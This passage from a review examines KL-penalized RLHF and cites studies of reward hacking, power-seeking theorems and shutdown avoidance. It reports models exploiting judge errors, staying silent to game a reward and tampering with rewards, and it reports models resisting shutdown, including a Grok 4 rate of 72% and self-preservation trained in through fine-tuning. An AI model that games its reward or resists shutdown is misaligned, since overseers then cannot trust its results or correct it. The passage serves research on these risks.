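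Their main argument is what they call a double dissociation. Reinforcement learning without KL minimization makes language models degenerate, while KL minimization without reinforcement learning, as in forward-KL training, works well. They conclude that the matching explains the success of RLHF and the reward maximization doesn't. The first half no longer holds so generally. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program checks the answer. In their own tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 52% accuracy without the penalty and 44% with it. (Accuracy doesn't measure variety, so the unpenalized model may still have narrowed its output.)

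In online discussion of the argument, critics replied that a model should usually give whichever answer looks best, with no randomness. Someone who wants ten varied answers can reward variety directly instead of relying on closeness to web text to supply it. On this view, the KL penalty mainly keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can adapt. Defenders answered that reward models will always contain errors, but that if the base model already reflects much of human knowledge and values, the reward only has to be accurate for text that resembles human writing.

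Another objection is that the penalty weight changes how much the evidence counts. Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once, but a weight of 0.02 has the same effect as counting it 50 times. Odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a polite reply then become about 10^30 to 1, and the "posterior" puts almost all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. Since the scale of a learned reward is partly arbitrary, it's hard to say which weight would make the update properly Bayesian.

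Critics also pointed out that a model controls only part of the text when it searches the web or talks with a person. Such a model is a policy acting in an environment, and its developers may want it to settle on one best action in each situation.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain one regularity in RLHF experiments, which is that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supplies part of the explanation by proving that, at the optimum,

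gain in reward = penalty weight × [KL(trained || base) + KL(base || trained)]

When the penalty is strong, the gain is proportional to 1/weight and both divergences are proportional to 1/weight², so the gain is proportional to the square root of either divergence. But the formula compares fully trained models at different penalty weights, while the experiments followed models during training.

The Bayesian and reward-maximizing descriptions predict the same behaviour for a fully trained model because they have the same optimum. So choosing between them doesn't settle whether a language model has a reason to avoid shutdown.

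### The training objective and the model's own goal

A training objective is a rule for adjusting a network's weights. The training software calculates rewards and divergences, and the finished model turns a prompt into probabilities for the next word. The model need not represent the target distribution or plan to bring the future closer to it. The distribution matchers in the earlier examples do plan in this way.

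In the software update example, a robot that plans usually blocks a ten-day update because it foresees the divergence on later trips. Suppose the managers instead train a network on single trips until it goes north 80% of the time. The network matches the target just as well, but nothing in its training connects an update request with the trips that follow. Its response to a request depends on how it generalizes to a new kind of question, which the KL formula doesn't determine.

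Long training episodes make the distinction less clear. If each episode lasted ten days and included the request, blocking the update would improve scores, so training would reinforce it. The network could learn this habit without any planning. But training only reinforces behavior for its effects within the episode, and only when the episodes contain an opportunity for it.

Some of the earlier results require only that a model's outputs approximate the target. These include the neglect of rare parts of the target, the severe penalty for outputs with zero target probability, and the effect of a base policy on how often an agent accepts shutdown. The incentives to acquire tools, replace the coin, protect the target, hide faults from staff or build unstoppable helpers arise only if the model plans to reduce future divergence or its training episodes are long enough to reward such behaviour.

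Even a language model that planned to optimize its own training objective would lack some of these incentives. The standard penalty compares only the model's choice of words with the base model's. The objective sets no target for the replies of users and tools, so the model would gain nothing by making people behave more typically, though it could still gain by influencing them if that raised its reward.

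### When power-seeking results reach trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the power-seeking theorems with training. They count only the goals in a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. Turner and Tadepalli counted all the rearrangements of a goal, and one objection to their approach is that training doesn't pick goals from such a list.

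In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. A reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both consistent with this training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. Rearranging the rewards of states it never visited in training doesn't affect how well a goal fits. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a state the agent can revisit therefore gives another compatible goal. Under this new goal the agent prefers to stay on, because it can collect the larger reward repeatedly. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine states and 99% for 99.

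The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. The last assumption is that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training.

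Several of these assumptions fit KL-penalized language models poorly. As described above, it is unclear whether such a model learns a goal at all. A random choice among compatible goals also seems unlikely, because the base model already has tendencies in situations that fine-tuning never covered, and the penalty helps preserve them. Those tendencies may favour survival, since people have written a great deal about not wanting to die. The last assumption is hard for any agent to meet. For example, a hospital robot that avoided shutdown would normally go straight back to the familiar corridors.

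### Whether a KL penalty limits reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. The KL penalty should limit it by keeping the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately. Two papers from 2024 identified ways this protection can fail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reward errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³, so its chance of exceeding a million is 10^−18. A policy that raises this chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0003 nats. If those extreme rewards are errors, the policy is no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward,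 policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the penalty does work. Two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of these models overrated. If a language model gave the best text they found as 1% of its answers, the divergence would rise by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

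The other problem is that a base model only approximates the people it imitates, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose those people never take some action, but the base model takes it 1% of the time. An agent that copies the base model then has infinite divergence from the people, even though its divergence from the base model is zero.

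Their main theorem concerns unprecedented situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator has to give every simple rule some probability in such a situation, because it can't rule out that people would follow that rule. An agent can therefore switch to a simple rule that earns nearly the maximum reward. Switching adds to the KL divergence only once, by an amount that depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the rule and when to switch. If that takes 50 extra bits, the total divergence is at most about 35 nats over the agent's whole life. More training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

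Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to do the same. The agent used much of its divergence allowance at the start to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added little divergence. Another language model, asked which teacher was better, preferred the base model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

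One proposed base policy gives each action the lowest probability that it has under any plausible model of the people the policy imitates, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. An agent close to this policy would also be close to those people, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

Later experiments give conflicting results on how much the penalty helps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, then had a stronger judge grade the results. They found similar reward hacking at penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues found large benefits in one setting and none in another. The table gives their test accuracies on GSM8K. Their own method, gradient regularization, penalizes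 steep gradients, which steers training towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

| Source of reward, model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
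| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When trained with a judge and no KL penalty, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this, but gradient regularization did better without limiting divergence from the base model. Excessive brackets and invented formatting tags could fool the judge, which was a small model, so the benefit may be smaller with a better judge.

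Another of their results shows that the target alone doesn't determine what training produces. They periodically reset the reference model in the penalty to the current model. In theory, i resets lead to the same optimum as dividing the penalty weight by i, but no fixed weight did as well as the resets. On a summarization task, a one-billion-parameter model trained with resets beat the reference summaries 78% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary KL penalty.

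Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this kind of departure in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Both earn the same reward, so at the KL-regularized optimum the wrong answer's share of accepted answers stays at the base model's 12.8%.

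Actual training, which often uses little or no KL penalty, moved this share in both directions. It fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, it averaged 16%, although runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With three times the learning rate, the share in this second case rose by an average of 60 percentage points. The share moved because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer made almost no difference.

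### Shutdown avoidance

The evidence on shutdown is much less direct. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown in questionnaires. But more RLHF training increases both the reward model's influence and the divergence from the base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* also warns that a model's choice to keep running in a constrained test doesn't show that self-preservation is one of its objectives.

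Thorstad reviews tests by Schlatter and colleagues on several commercial models from 2025. Instructing models to comply with shutdown requests reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task, and to 2% when shutdown was given priority over every other instruction. That wording had such a large effect suggests confusion about priorities more than a firm preference for staying on. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the remaining twelve models count against widespread resistance. Because the models came from different companies and were trained differently, differences between them aren't evidence of what the KL term does.

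Self-preservation can also appear without any reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples were single replies that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, partly because shutdown would lose unfinished work. An auditor model then held conversations of up to eight turns with the trained models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored self-preservation from 1 to 10. Self-preservation carried over to these conversations, most strongly with one of the three formats for the training answers. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued openly for its survival without refusing or deceiving anyone. This fits the earlier finding that a target can contain a preference for survival even if nothing else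 in the objective rewards it.

Other studies show that reinforcement learning can produce worrying behaviour. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit them. One of the loopholes involved tampering with the reward. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its payoff against a cooperative opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player scores more by betraying a cooperative partner. The model also became more selfish in tests unrelated to the game.

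None of these studies isolates the KL term. No published experiment appears to have trained the same base model on the same reward at several penalty weights and then measured shutdown avoidance or any other instrumental behaviour. The sweep by Liu and colleagues has the right design but measured only reward hacking.

The formula for the target predicts what such an experiment would find if training reached the optimum. Suppose the base model avoids shutdown 2% of the time. If avoiding shutdown doesn't affect the reward, the rate stays at 2% whatever the penalty weight. If avoiding shutdown lets the model finish work worth one extra unit of reward, the rate is 5% at a weight of 1, 75% at 0.2 and 99.8% at 0.1. If avoidance rose without any difference in reward, the cause would have to be the training process itself, as it was for some of the wrong answers in the multiplication experiment.
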